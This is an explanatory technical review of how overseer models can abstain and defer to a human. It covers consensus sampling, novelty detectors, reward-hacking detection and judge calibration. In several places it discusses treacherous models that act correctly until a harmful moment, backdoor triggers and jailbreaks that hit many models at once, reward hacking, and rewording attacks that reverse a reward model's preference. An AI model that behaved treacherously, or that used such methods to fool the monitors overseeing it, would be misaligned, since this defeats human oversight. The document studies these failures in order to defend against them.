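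The main theorem limits the probability of an unsafe output to r times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the method samples an output y from the average of all k models' distributions, then accepts it with probability equal to the ratio above. Multiplying these two probabilities cancels the average over all k models, so the chance of outputting y in that round is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That average can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest, and r rounds multiply the risk by at most r. The proof makes no assumption about how the remaining models behave.

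The limit on abstentions also requires more than half of the models to be safe and the safe ones to overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after r rounds is at most 0.9^r. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the permitted risk by 44. Developers can accept that increase if the safe models' risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a hundred.

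Independently trained language models may hardly overlap on long texts, because small differences in style add up. Approve-or-reject verdicts avoid this problem because there are only two possible outputs. Suppose two sound overseer models give approval of the vase-breaking movement probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, and a corrupted one gives it 1. In each round, the method gives each verdict the average of the two lowest probabilities the models assign it, so it approves with probability (0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.015 and rejects with probability (0 + 0.98)/2 = 0.49. After five rounds, it has approved with a probability of about 2.9% and abstained with a probability of about 3%. Picking one model at random would have approved about 34% of the time.

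Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so the test did not show how the method performs when safe sources have low overlap.

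*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method abstains too often to be useful, and that colluding models can weaken it. It proposes a variant that never abstains and instead returns one of its rejected outputs if it has accepted nothing after all the rounds. The variant's risk bound includes the chance of this happening, which is small only if the models overlap, and in that case the original method would rarely abstain either. For an overseer model, the variant would remove the query to the human exactly when the models disagree.

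### Does the right model keep enough weight?

All these schemes assume that a good candidate is present and has enough weight. In the comments on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post in which Cohen presented the imitation result, Christiano showed that a low weight can lead to many queries. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of the manager, one of them right, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a different wrong model makes a mistake and the rest are right. On every decision, then, exactly one model disagrees with the rest, and the system can't tell whether it is the right model, so it has to query every time.

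The number of queries can thus grow in proportion to 1/w. If the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a model, and the right model takes a trillion bits, 1/w is 2 to the power of a trillion. Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail on ordinary data long before that many queries. The dangerous ones predict as well as the true model until a moment when an error does serious harm. He thinks the important quantity is how much weight these "treacherous" models have compared with the true one.

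Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turned this into an algorithm in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. She assumes that treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and that the right model has at least δ. For each yes-or-no question, the system adds up the prior weights of the remaining models on each side. It predicts if all the remaining models agree, or if one side leads by more than ε, which treacherous models can't achieve by themselves. Otherwise it queries the human. While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, the system queries only when the sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ. The system makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries in total. For ε = 1/100 and δ = 1/10,000, that is a little over 100, while querying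 on every disagreement could take almost 10,000.

Christiano accepted this for humans whose answers don't vary, but thought that ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected a much lower ratio, because a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it, which should make it longer than the true model. Christiano disagreed, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Neither had a proof. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) has since disputed six arguments that advanced imitators threaten human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016.

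Evan Hubinger asked whether treacherous models could copy the true model until it dropped out of the leading group, and then all err together. Copying wouldn't achieve this, because models that make the same predictions keep the same relative weights. michaelcohen pointed out that the inverse of the true model's weight never rises in expectation. If that weight starts at 1/1,000, the probability that it ever falls to 1/100,000 is at most 1%. The guarantee of 1 − α/w comes from this bound. But the developer has to choose α without knowing w, and if α is too high, the imitator may discard the true model before the first query.

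Neural networks pose a further difficulty because training normally produces one network rather than a weighted list of predictors. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, so they may make the same mistakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. An attacker has to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models, but some "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, already work on many models at once.

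This can happen without anyone attacking the overseer models. If three networks all assign a probability of 0.99 to approval of the vase-breaking movement, consensus sampling will accept its first sample, and an imitator that has kept only these three models will not query the manager.

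## How do practical novelty detectors work?

Even when several overseer models make the same mistake about the vase, the features one of them computes for it may differ from those it computed for every earlier proposal. A novelty detector turns a sign of unfamiliarity like this into a score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In the office, a flag would make the overseer model abstain and ask the manager.

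### Setting the threshold

Here, a higher score means a less familiar input, although many papers reverse the sign. The developer can set the threshold as in conformal prediction, by ranking the scores of routine proposals held out from training. This doesn't require the manager's verdicts on those proposals. If the threshold is the 950th smallest of 1,000 scores, about 5% of later routine proposals will exceed it, causing about 50 unnecessary queries for every 1,000 routine proposals a day. Using the 990th smallest score would cut this to about ten, but more novel inputs would also go undetected.

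This procedure requires no novel inputs, which nobody can collect in advance. Because it uses none, it controls only false alarms. How many novel inputs exceed the threshold depends on what those inputs are.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers test detectors on inputs known to be novel, such as photographs of objects that were missing from the training classes. The most common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random novel input a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar proposals score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two novel ones score 3.5 and 5. The novel proposal has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower one means the detector tends to rank novel inputs as more familiar than the familiar ones.

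The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore also report the FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) and many later benchmarks count familiar inputs as positive, so the FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Other authors count novel inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of novel ones.

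The two measures can rank detectors differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *MahaVar* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.918 for a nearest-neighbour detector and 0.901 for an energy-based one (both explained below). But the nearest-neighbour detector has an FPR95 of 46%, compared with 40% for the energy-based detector, so it misses more novel images at the usual threshold.

Neither measure depends on how rare novelty is. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 involves a vase, and the detector flags 5% of routine proposals and 60% of those with vases. Then only about one flag in 84 will be for a vase. A manager who sees so many false alarms may stop reading the flags carefully.

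A high AUROC can also come from a trivial difference between the two test sets. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a detector that separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length.

### Output confidence

The simplest detectors use only the model's output. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities:

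p(c) = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as unfamiliar if the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class is low. The probability doesn't have to be well calibrated for this to work. The paper's classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was usually more confident about real digits, so the AUROC was still 0.90.

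With this score, an overseer model would flag the familiar second cup of coffee and could still pass the vase.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also depends on their level, which they call the energy:

E = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

Here T is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the logits for "approve" and "reject" are 10 and 5 for one proposal, and 5 and 0 for another. The model gives both proposals a 99.3% probability of approval, but their energies are about −10 and −5, so an energy detector treats the second as less familiar. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919.

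Ordinary training doesn't necessarily lower the energy of familiar inputs, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. Using energy as a novelty score also makes little sense for a reward model that gives each output a single number. With only one logit, the energy is minus the reward, so the detector would treat every highly rated output as familiar.

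### Distance in feature space

The last layers of a network represent each input as a list of numbers, its features. A distance-based detector flags an input whose features are far from those of familiar inputs. The nearest-neighbour version uses the distance to the kth closest training input:

score = ‖h(x) − h_(k)(x)‖

where h(x) is the feature vector of the new input and h_(k)(x) that of its kth neighbour. This makes no assumption about the shape of the familiar data, but the developer has to keep all the feature vectors. A million vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 16 gigabytes. *CORE* (2026) describes a further weakness called hubness. In high dimensions, a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of a great many inputs, which makes some novel inputs seem close to the familiar data.

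Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, even if familiar inputs vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. The developer computes the mean μ of the familiar features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance is

d² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

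If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adding the results. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have mean 0. One measures how far the arm moves and has a variance of 1. The other measures how fragile the nearby objects are and has a variance of 0.01, because the counter has only held sturdy mugs.

- A long movement past a mug is at (2, 0), so d² = 2²/1 + 0²/0.01 = 4.
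- An average movement past a vase is at (0, 1), so d² = 0²/1 + 1²/0.01 = 100.

The vase is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, at 1 compared with 2 for the long movement. But familiar proposals hardly vary in the vase's direction, so the vase is ten standard deviations from the mean, while the long movement is only two.

If the features follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold without sorting. With two features, the probability that a familiar input exceeds d² is exp(−d²/2). This probability is 13.5% for the long movement and about 2 in 10²² for the vase. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this test inside a reward model and flags outputs whose probability is below a cut-off such as 1%, which corresponds to a d² of 9.2 in the two-feature example. Real features are rarely exactly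 normal, so a threshold set from held-out familiar inputs is safer.

For classifiers, developers usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest one. The covariance matrix is harder to estimate because, with 4,096 features, it contains about 8.4 million different numbers. Errors in the small variances matter most. If the developer estimated the fragility variance as 0.001 instead of 0.01, an ordinary mug at (0, 0.2) would have a squared distance of 40 instead of 4. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance. This variant was the best detector in 30 of 44 cases with photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

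Language models produce a feature vector for every token (a word or part of one). Developers often average these vectors before computing a distance, but the average can hide novelty. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while novel texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0). The paper's detector instead learns how to weight the tokens. In a test on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, with CNN and Daily Mail articles as the novel inputs, its FPR95 was 13%, compared with 92% for the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

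### Density under a generative model

A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of an input x, so a detector can use −log p(x) as a novelty score and flag inputs with low density. The Mahalanobis distance d is a special case, because −log p(x) for a normal distribution is d²/2 plus a constant.

A normalising flow can fit more complicated shapes. It is an invertible network g that maps familiar inputs to a standard normal distribution, and it gives the density as

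log p(x) = log N(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where N is the normal density and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. Developers can also fit a flow to a network's features, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) did with language-model activations. A novel input can have a high density under such models, sometimes higher than familiar inputs.

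For text, the usual score is the log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the previous ones. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the average is 2 bits. Unusual wording raises the score, so an oddly phrased request for coffee could trigger a query even though the action is routine.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the perplexity of a model's own output as a novelty detector. In summarisation, its average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance on output features. In translation, its average FPR95 was 77%, slightly better than the 81% to 86% of the standard distance methods. They attribute the difference to aleatoric uncertainty, which is higher in summarisation because an article has more good summaries than a sentence has good translations. The model therefore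 assigns low probabilities to the words of a summary even when the article is familiar.

### Disagreement

An ensemble's score is usually the variance of its members' predictions. If three overseer models give the vase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11. If they all give the second cup of coffee 0.5, the variance is 0, so the ensemble doesn't flag the cup, and neither does the imitator of Cohen and colleagues. *SABRE* (2026) traces deep ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks, to a 2017 paper.

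Dropout is a substitute for training several networks separately, and it takes less computation. The developer trains one network while randomly switching off some of its units at each step, and keeps switching units off when the network is in use. Running the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time, gives several predictions. These all come from the same trained weights, so they may share even more mistakes than predictions from separately trained networks.

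### Distance-aware output layers

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the data. It needs a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, for example exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between them. Its variance at a new input is

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where k on its own is the list of similarities between x and the training inputs, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, σ² is the noise in the answers, and I is the identity matrix. With a single noise-free training input, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−r²). The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. If k is instead a linear measure of similarity, the variance does much the same job as the checks in Strehl and Littman's KWIK algorithm, since it is large in directions that earlier inputs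 hardly covered.

Developers can replace a network's output layer with a Gaussian process, so that one network gives both a verdict and a variance. But the variance depends on the distance between features, so it will be low if the network gives the vase almost the same features as a mug. Training therefore has to limit how much each layer can shrink the distance between inputs. An exact Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs, so large systems use approximations.

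### Prediction error of a student network

In random network distillation, the developer takes a network T with fixed random weights and trains a second network P, the student, to reproduce its output on familiar inputs. The score for a new input is the student's error:

score = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

The target has no useful meaning. The student learns to match the target where it has training data and will probably be wrong elsewhere, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. The method needs only inputs, not human verdicts.

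Like KWIK, random network distillation comes from exploration in reinforcement learning. A student network learns to predict a target network's output, and the agent received a bonus for reaching somewhere new when the student's error was large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty by subtracting the error from a reward model's score. It uses one of the reward model's hidden layers as the target, which worked better than a random network. The student mustn't learn the target too well, because if it reproduced the target's calculation exactly, its error would be zero on novel inputs too.

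### Training on example outliers

A developer who has examples of unusual inputs can train the model to respond to them differently. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class the same probability on the outliers, which for an overseer model would mean 0.5 for "approve" and 0.5 for "reject". Liu and colleagues train on energy instead. They add a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, E_in − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E_out)²

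Energy-based training pushes the energy of familiar inputs (E_in) below a limit m_in and the energy of outliers (E_out) above a limit m_out. With a large and varied set of web images as outliers, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

The test images came from other collections, but what made them novel may still have resembled something in such a varied set. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training data from those particular outliers. Suppose the outliers for the coffee robot are counters with laptops and potted plants. "Flag electronics and plants" and "flag anything that isn't a mug" both fit the training data, but only the second rule would flag the vase. So the developer faces the original problem again,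 this time with the detector's rule instead of the manager's.

### What each family requires

| Family | What the developer needs first | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | A trained classifier | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance of familiar features | One matrix calculation |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of familiar inputs | A search through them |
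| Density | A generative model of familiar inputs | One pass through that model |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | One pass through each |
| Dropout | One network trained with dropout | Several passes |
| Gaussian-process layer | A network trained with this layer | A small calculation |
| Student network | A student trained on familiar inputs | A pass through the student and the target |
| Outlier training | Example outliers and further training | Almost none |

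Only outlier training requires labelled outliers by design, but the other methods often use them too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 detectors that nominally need no outliers in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tuned those with adjustable settings on a validation set of familiar and novel images. A developer who doesn't know what will appear on the counter can't tune a detector this way, and may get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

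It can take labels even to determine whether high or low scores indicate the texts a detector should flag. Saghir measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of ordinary texts in a language model's feature space. Hateful texts tended to get lower distances than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained information that helps distinguish the two.

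The average of the hateful texts was farther from the centre of the familiar data, but the hateful texts varied less among themselves. A group's mean squared distance from the centre is the squared distance to its average plus its spread around that average. If ordinary texts have a mean squared distance of 9, and the hateful texts have an average at squared distance 2 and a spread of 5, then the hateful texts have a mean squared distance of 7 and look more familiar than the ordinary ones. Reversing the score would help with hate speech, but it would make the score rank spam wrongly, which it had ranked correctly with an AUROC of 0.742. Only labelled examples can show which direction is right. Such reversals may be uncommon, since Saghir found no clear case in ten other datasets.

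### How the families compare

No family of detectors is best across recent benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues tested their 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. No detector was best for every classifier, and softmax confidence ranked low on average. Several leading detectors did best on classifiers trained the standard way, probably because their inventors had designed them for such classifiers. But softmax confidence clearly did best on medical images in *MARVEL* (2026), with AUROCs about 0.15 to 0.2 higher than those of the distance methods.

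As in the medical-imaging comparison, a good novelty detector can be poor at catching mistakes. In the benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect verdicts on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.85, while nearest neighbours scored only 0.63. GRAM, a detector that uses feature statistics from many layers, scored 0.90 for novelty and 0.50 for mistakes. An overseer model with GRAM might notice the vase, but it would be no better at catching wrong verdicts about mugs than if it abstained at random.

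Most of these results come from classifiers, whose features tend to form a cluster for each class. Networks that output a single number, as reward models do, may not have such clusters. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, holding out groups such as carbides or cubic crystals as the novel inputs. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531. They also trained classifiers on labelled familiar and novel examples to test whether the features contained any sign of novelty. In some settings these classifiers were almost perfect, so a better detector could have worked. In most settings they did no better than chance, which suggests that the networks had discarded the relevant information.

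The distance and density detectors did better when the networks made larger errors on the novel materials, which is when a warning is most useful. But abstaining on the inputs with the highest scores achieved only 14% to 37%, depending on the detector, of the improvement over random abstention that was possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

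## How well do detectors work on reward models and AI judges?

A reward model outputs a single number, as do the materials networks in *MOOD*, on which the best detector barely beat chance. But most reward models start out as language models. In the usual construction, described by Miao and colleagues, the developer adds one linear layer to a fine-tuned language model to turn its last features into a score. Those features may contain a lot of information about a text that the score doesn't reflect, and a detector could use it.

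### Typical answers to maths questions

Errors in a reward model do the most damage when a search favors outputs that the model overrates. In best-of-N sampling, a simple search of this kind, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Accuracy often rises with N at first and then falls, because a larger sample contains more strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when high scores come from a reward model's errors rather than from good outputs.

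Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this with their student network, whose prediction error they subtract from the reward. They had a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The student trained on the model's own answers to at most 5,000 other GSM8K problems, without any human verdicts. The researchers then applied the same student to MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and to BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. All three collections come with known right answers. At N = 512, the three methods selected a correct answer this often:

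| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell by almost eight points as N grew. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell by only 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5%, but this compares their method's peak with the reward model's final result. At N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

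The penalty alone, shown in the last column, beat the reward model on all three collections and beat the combination on two. This is surprising because the penalty does not measure quality. It selects the answer whose features the student predicts best, which means the most typical one.

Part of the explanation is that a competent model's typical answer is often right. The reward model's best result on BIG-Bench Hard at any N was 17.3%. That includes N = 1, where every method returns the only answer available, so a single random answer can't have been right much more often than that. The most typical of 512 answers was right 22.1% of the time, so typicality was some indication of correctness. It can't help when the language model's usual answer is wrong, because the penalty then favours that mistake.

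Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems the detector works partly by filtering out badly formatted answers. The instructions for GSM8K told the model to put its final number after a row of hash signs. On a problem about laundry, the reward model gave first place among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong one that ignored this instruction. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On a problem about a pet shop, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

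The result on BIG-Bench Hard also looks like a formatting problem. Many of its questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score far above 1.7%. The reward model probably favoured responses whose final answer the scoring program couldn't read. If so, a few lines of code that rejected such responses might have produced much of the gain. The paper compares the method with other ways of sampling, but not with a simple format check.

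### Are good unusual answers penalised?

Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty helps in a simplified setting where rewards are linear. Suppose two numbers describe each answer, and only the first affects its true quality. The second was always zero in the familiar data, so training did nothing to correct its weight, which happens to be 2:

- Answer A is (3, 0). Its true score is 3, and the reward model also gives it 3.
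- Answer B is (1, 2). Its true score is 1, but the reward model gives it 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

Best-of-N sampling picks B. The student's error grows with the size of the second number, because that number never varied in the student's training data. If the penalty is 2 points per unit, B's score falls to 1, and the method picks A instead.

If both numbers are independent and normally distributed across answers, with mean zero and the same variance, best-of-N sampling achieves on average only 1/√5, or 45%, of the best true score available, however large N is. With the penalty, the expected shortfall stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, while the best available score grows in proportion to √(log N), so the relative loss shrinks to zero as N increases.

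This proof assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better. If the second number were worth 2 points per unit, B's score of 5 would be correct, but the penalty would still reject B. So the theorem does not cover good unusual answers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about good solutions that look unusual, because a good solution to a school maths problem in a prescribed format rarely looks strange. A more open task, such as finding a better way to make coffee, could have good solutions that nobody has tried. In a test of different penalty strengths on GSM8K, the detector alone scored 79.8% at N = 512, slightly below the 81.0% of the best combination with the reward model. The reward model was therefore still contributing some useful information about quality.

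In the same test, the penalty had to be strong to help much. On a scale where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 the detector alone, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%, hardly better than no penalty, while weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0%. (The paper's appendix gives the weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results.) With a random network as the student's target, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at N = 512. The best weight also depends on how bad the reward model is, since on BIG-Bench Hard the detector did best alone. Finding the best weight requires questions with known answers.

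In an office version, the student should also train on the proposals the manager has judged. The original student learned what is typical of the language model's own answers, as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If the robot had proposed reaching past a vase a thousand times, such proposals would be typical of the robot even if the manager had never judged one. The developer would also have to add a threshold for abstaining, because best-of-N sampling always returns an answer.

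### Outliers among compressed features

Miao and colleagues change the reward model itself. Their design, InfoRM, puts a narrow passage between the language model and the score, so that only information useful for predicting human preferences is likely to get through. For each output, an encoder computes a mean and a variance for every compressed feature and draws a random value from the resulting normal distribution. The score depends only on these values. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, training maximises

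log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − β · (K_w + K_l)

where s_w and s_l are the compressed features, g turns them into scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). K measures how far the feature distributions for an output depart from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the price of doing so.

A feature with mean m and variance v adds ½(m² + v − 1 − log v) to K. If m is 0 and v is 1 for every output, the feature is pure noise and adds nothing. A feature with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 gives the scoring layer much more information about the output, and adds 2.7. Training therefore tends to remove a feature unless it improves the prediction of human choices enough to outweigh what it adds to K.

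Detection then uses the Mahalanobis test on the compressed features to find outliers among the responses that the language model writes after reinforcement learning begins. The familiar examples are responses it wrote before then. Miao and colleagues tried this with four language models and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 marked the later responses that showed known signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, missing the point of the question, or repetition. The marked responses were consistently far from the familiar ones, while the others mostly stayed close. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use this share to decide when to stop training.

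This is somewhat reassuring about good unusual outputs. Reinforcement learning changed the model's responses, but the changes that GPT-4 didn't object to mostly didn't make them outliers.

The result depends on the compression. Among the features of a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate reward hacking, so a developer can't attach this detector to an existing model and has to train a new reward model. Even among the compressed features, ordinary distance and the angle between feature vectors didn't clearly separate the marked responses in Miao and colleagues' comparison.

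The researchers also penalized the reward during training by subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. With Llama 2 7B and prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the responses from InfoRM with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and those from InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with ties in the rest. The figures were closer on prompts that test helpfulness, at 28.2% and 24.2%, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible reward hacking.

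The usual safeguard is a penalty that keeps the probability of each word close to its value before reinforcement learning. The outlier penalty beat InfoRM with this safeguard in 57.0% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost in 13.0%. On harmlessness, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%. Penalising only outliers seems to leave more room for useful changes than keeping every word near its old probability.

None of these comparisons had known right answers. GPT-4 judged which responses were hacked and which were better, and its instructions listed known kinds of reward hacking, so it could have labeled a new kind as normal. Before applying the outlier test, the researchers removed the most unusual familiar responses to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This makes the familiar group look less varied than it is, so a nominal 1% threshold may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

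The evidence for the reward model is firmer than the evidence for the detector. On Reward Bench, a collection of comparisons with fixed correct choices, InfoRM based on Llama 2 7B chose correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a standard reward model. The two were about equally accurate on data like their training data.

### Rewording that reverses a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests detectors on inputs designed to fool a reward model. It takes pairs of answers that the reward model ranks correctly, according to the labels, and changes the wording to try to reverse the ranking. One method finds the five tokens in each answer that most affect the score and has GPT-4o reword the text at those points, for up to fifteen rounds. Another adds a phrase such as "This response may be harmful" to the better answer and praise to the worse one. On Anthropic's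 harmlessness data, the first method reversed 41% of the initially correct rankings by Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong public reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the second reversed 36%.

The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. The idea is that each entry will stand for something more specific than a raw feature does. To train the autoencoder, the developer minimises

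(error in reconstructing the raw features) + λ · (sum of the active entries)

Here the list has 16,384 entries. For each pair of answers, the detector averages the entries over each answer's tokens and takes the absolute differences between the two averages. A small classifier then learns to separate reversed pairs from untouched ones. For comparison, the study trained the same kind of classifier on the raw features. It then tested both on injected phrases and paraphrases from sources they hadn't trained on:

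| Change to the answers | Raw features: accuracy | Raw features: AUROC | Sparse features: accuracy | Sparse features: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases from training | 68.9% | 0.786 | 93.9% | 0.984 |
| New phrases | 54.9% | 0.746 | 83.1% | 0.975 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 50.9% | 0.554 | 94.6% | 0.988 |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 53.5% | 0.648 | 72.5% | 0.896 |

On new phrases, the raw-feature detector was not much more accurate than chance, but it still tended to rank reversed pairs above untouched ones (AUROC 0.746). Its threshold, learned from the old phrases, was wrong for the new ones. The sparse-feature detector had the same problem with Claude's paraphrases, which it ranked well but classified correctly only 72.5% of the time. Correcting either threshold would require examples of the new changes.

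The transfer test covers one reward model and one dataset, and the new changes were of the same two kinds as the old ones. The detector was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, so the method is closer to outlier training than to a general test for novelty. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves entirely new kinds of change to future work.

Another limitation is that the classifier learned to separate untouched pairs from pairs in which GPT-4o's rewording had misled the reward model. It could do this by recognising any text that GPT-4o had reworded, misleading or not. Running it on rewordings that left the preference unchanged would have tested this. If the classifier flagged those too, an overseer model that used it would query the manager whenever somebody edited a proposal.

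The right answers are also only partly known. They come from human preferences or reference answers for the original texts, and the study assumes that the better answer stays better after the change. That assumption is reasonable for a careful paraphrase, but less clearly so when the change adds a closing warning that the answer may be harmful, since a person might well like that answer less.

The study also used the sparse features to correct the reward model's scores. This restored 68.7% of the preferences that new phrases had reversed, but only 17.8% of those that Claude's paraphrases had reversed. Detecting the problem was much easier than repairing it, which favours abstaining, because abstaining only requires flagging the comparison and sending it to a person. However, this detector needs two answers to compare, so it would have to be changed before it could judge a single proposal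 from the robot.

### Can an AI judge tell when it is wrong?

An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions to evaluate outputs, as GPT-4 did for InfoRM. A judge needs no separate detector if its softmax confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, shows when it is likely to be wrong.

Plaut and two co-authors studied this measure in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2025). They found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot leaves its probabilities miscalibrated, but that they still help to predict which answers are correct. Suppose a model gives half its answers a probability of 99% and is right on 85% of them, and gives the other half 90% and is right on 60%. Both probabilities are far too high, but the answers with the higher probability are right more often. If the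 model answers everything, it is right 72.5% of the time. If it abstains when its probability is below 95%, it answers only half the questions but is right on 85% of those. A developer can find a suitable threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers.

A judge choosing the better of two outputs is answering something like a multiple-choice question, so its probabilities may be useful in the same way. But the correct option is now the one the human overseer would prefer, and a judge that favours long answers may be just as confident when the overseer prefers the short one. The developer would need to set and check the confidence threshold using the overseer's own verdicts.

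Judges can also be sensitive to the order of the two outputs they compare. Miao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, once in each order. An overseer model could do the same and abstain if the two verdicts differ. This would catch choices that depend on position, but not a wrong preference that holds in both orders.

Instead of measuring confidence, a developer can train a model to recognise what it can't do. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this with two language models of seven and eight billion parameters. They worked with tasks in general rather than with judging:

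1. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It classifies each task eight times.
3. Its reward for a task is the share of the eight classifications that agree with the majority.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and the cycle repeats up to thirty times.

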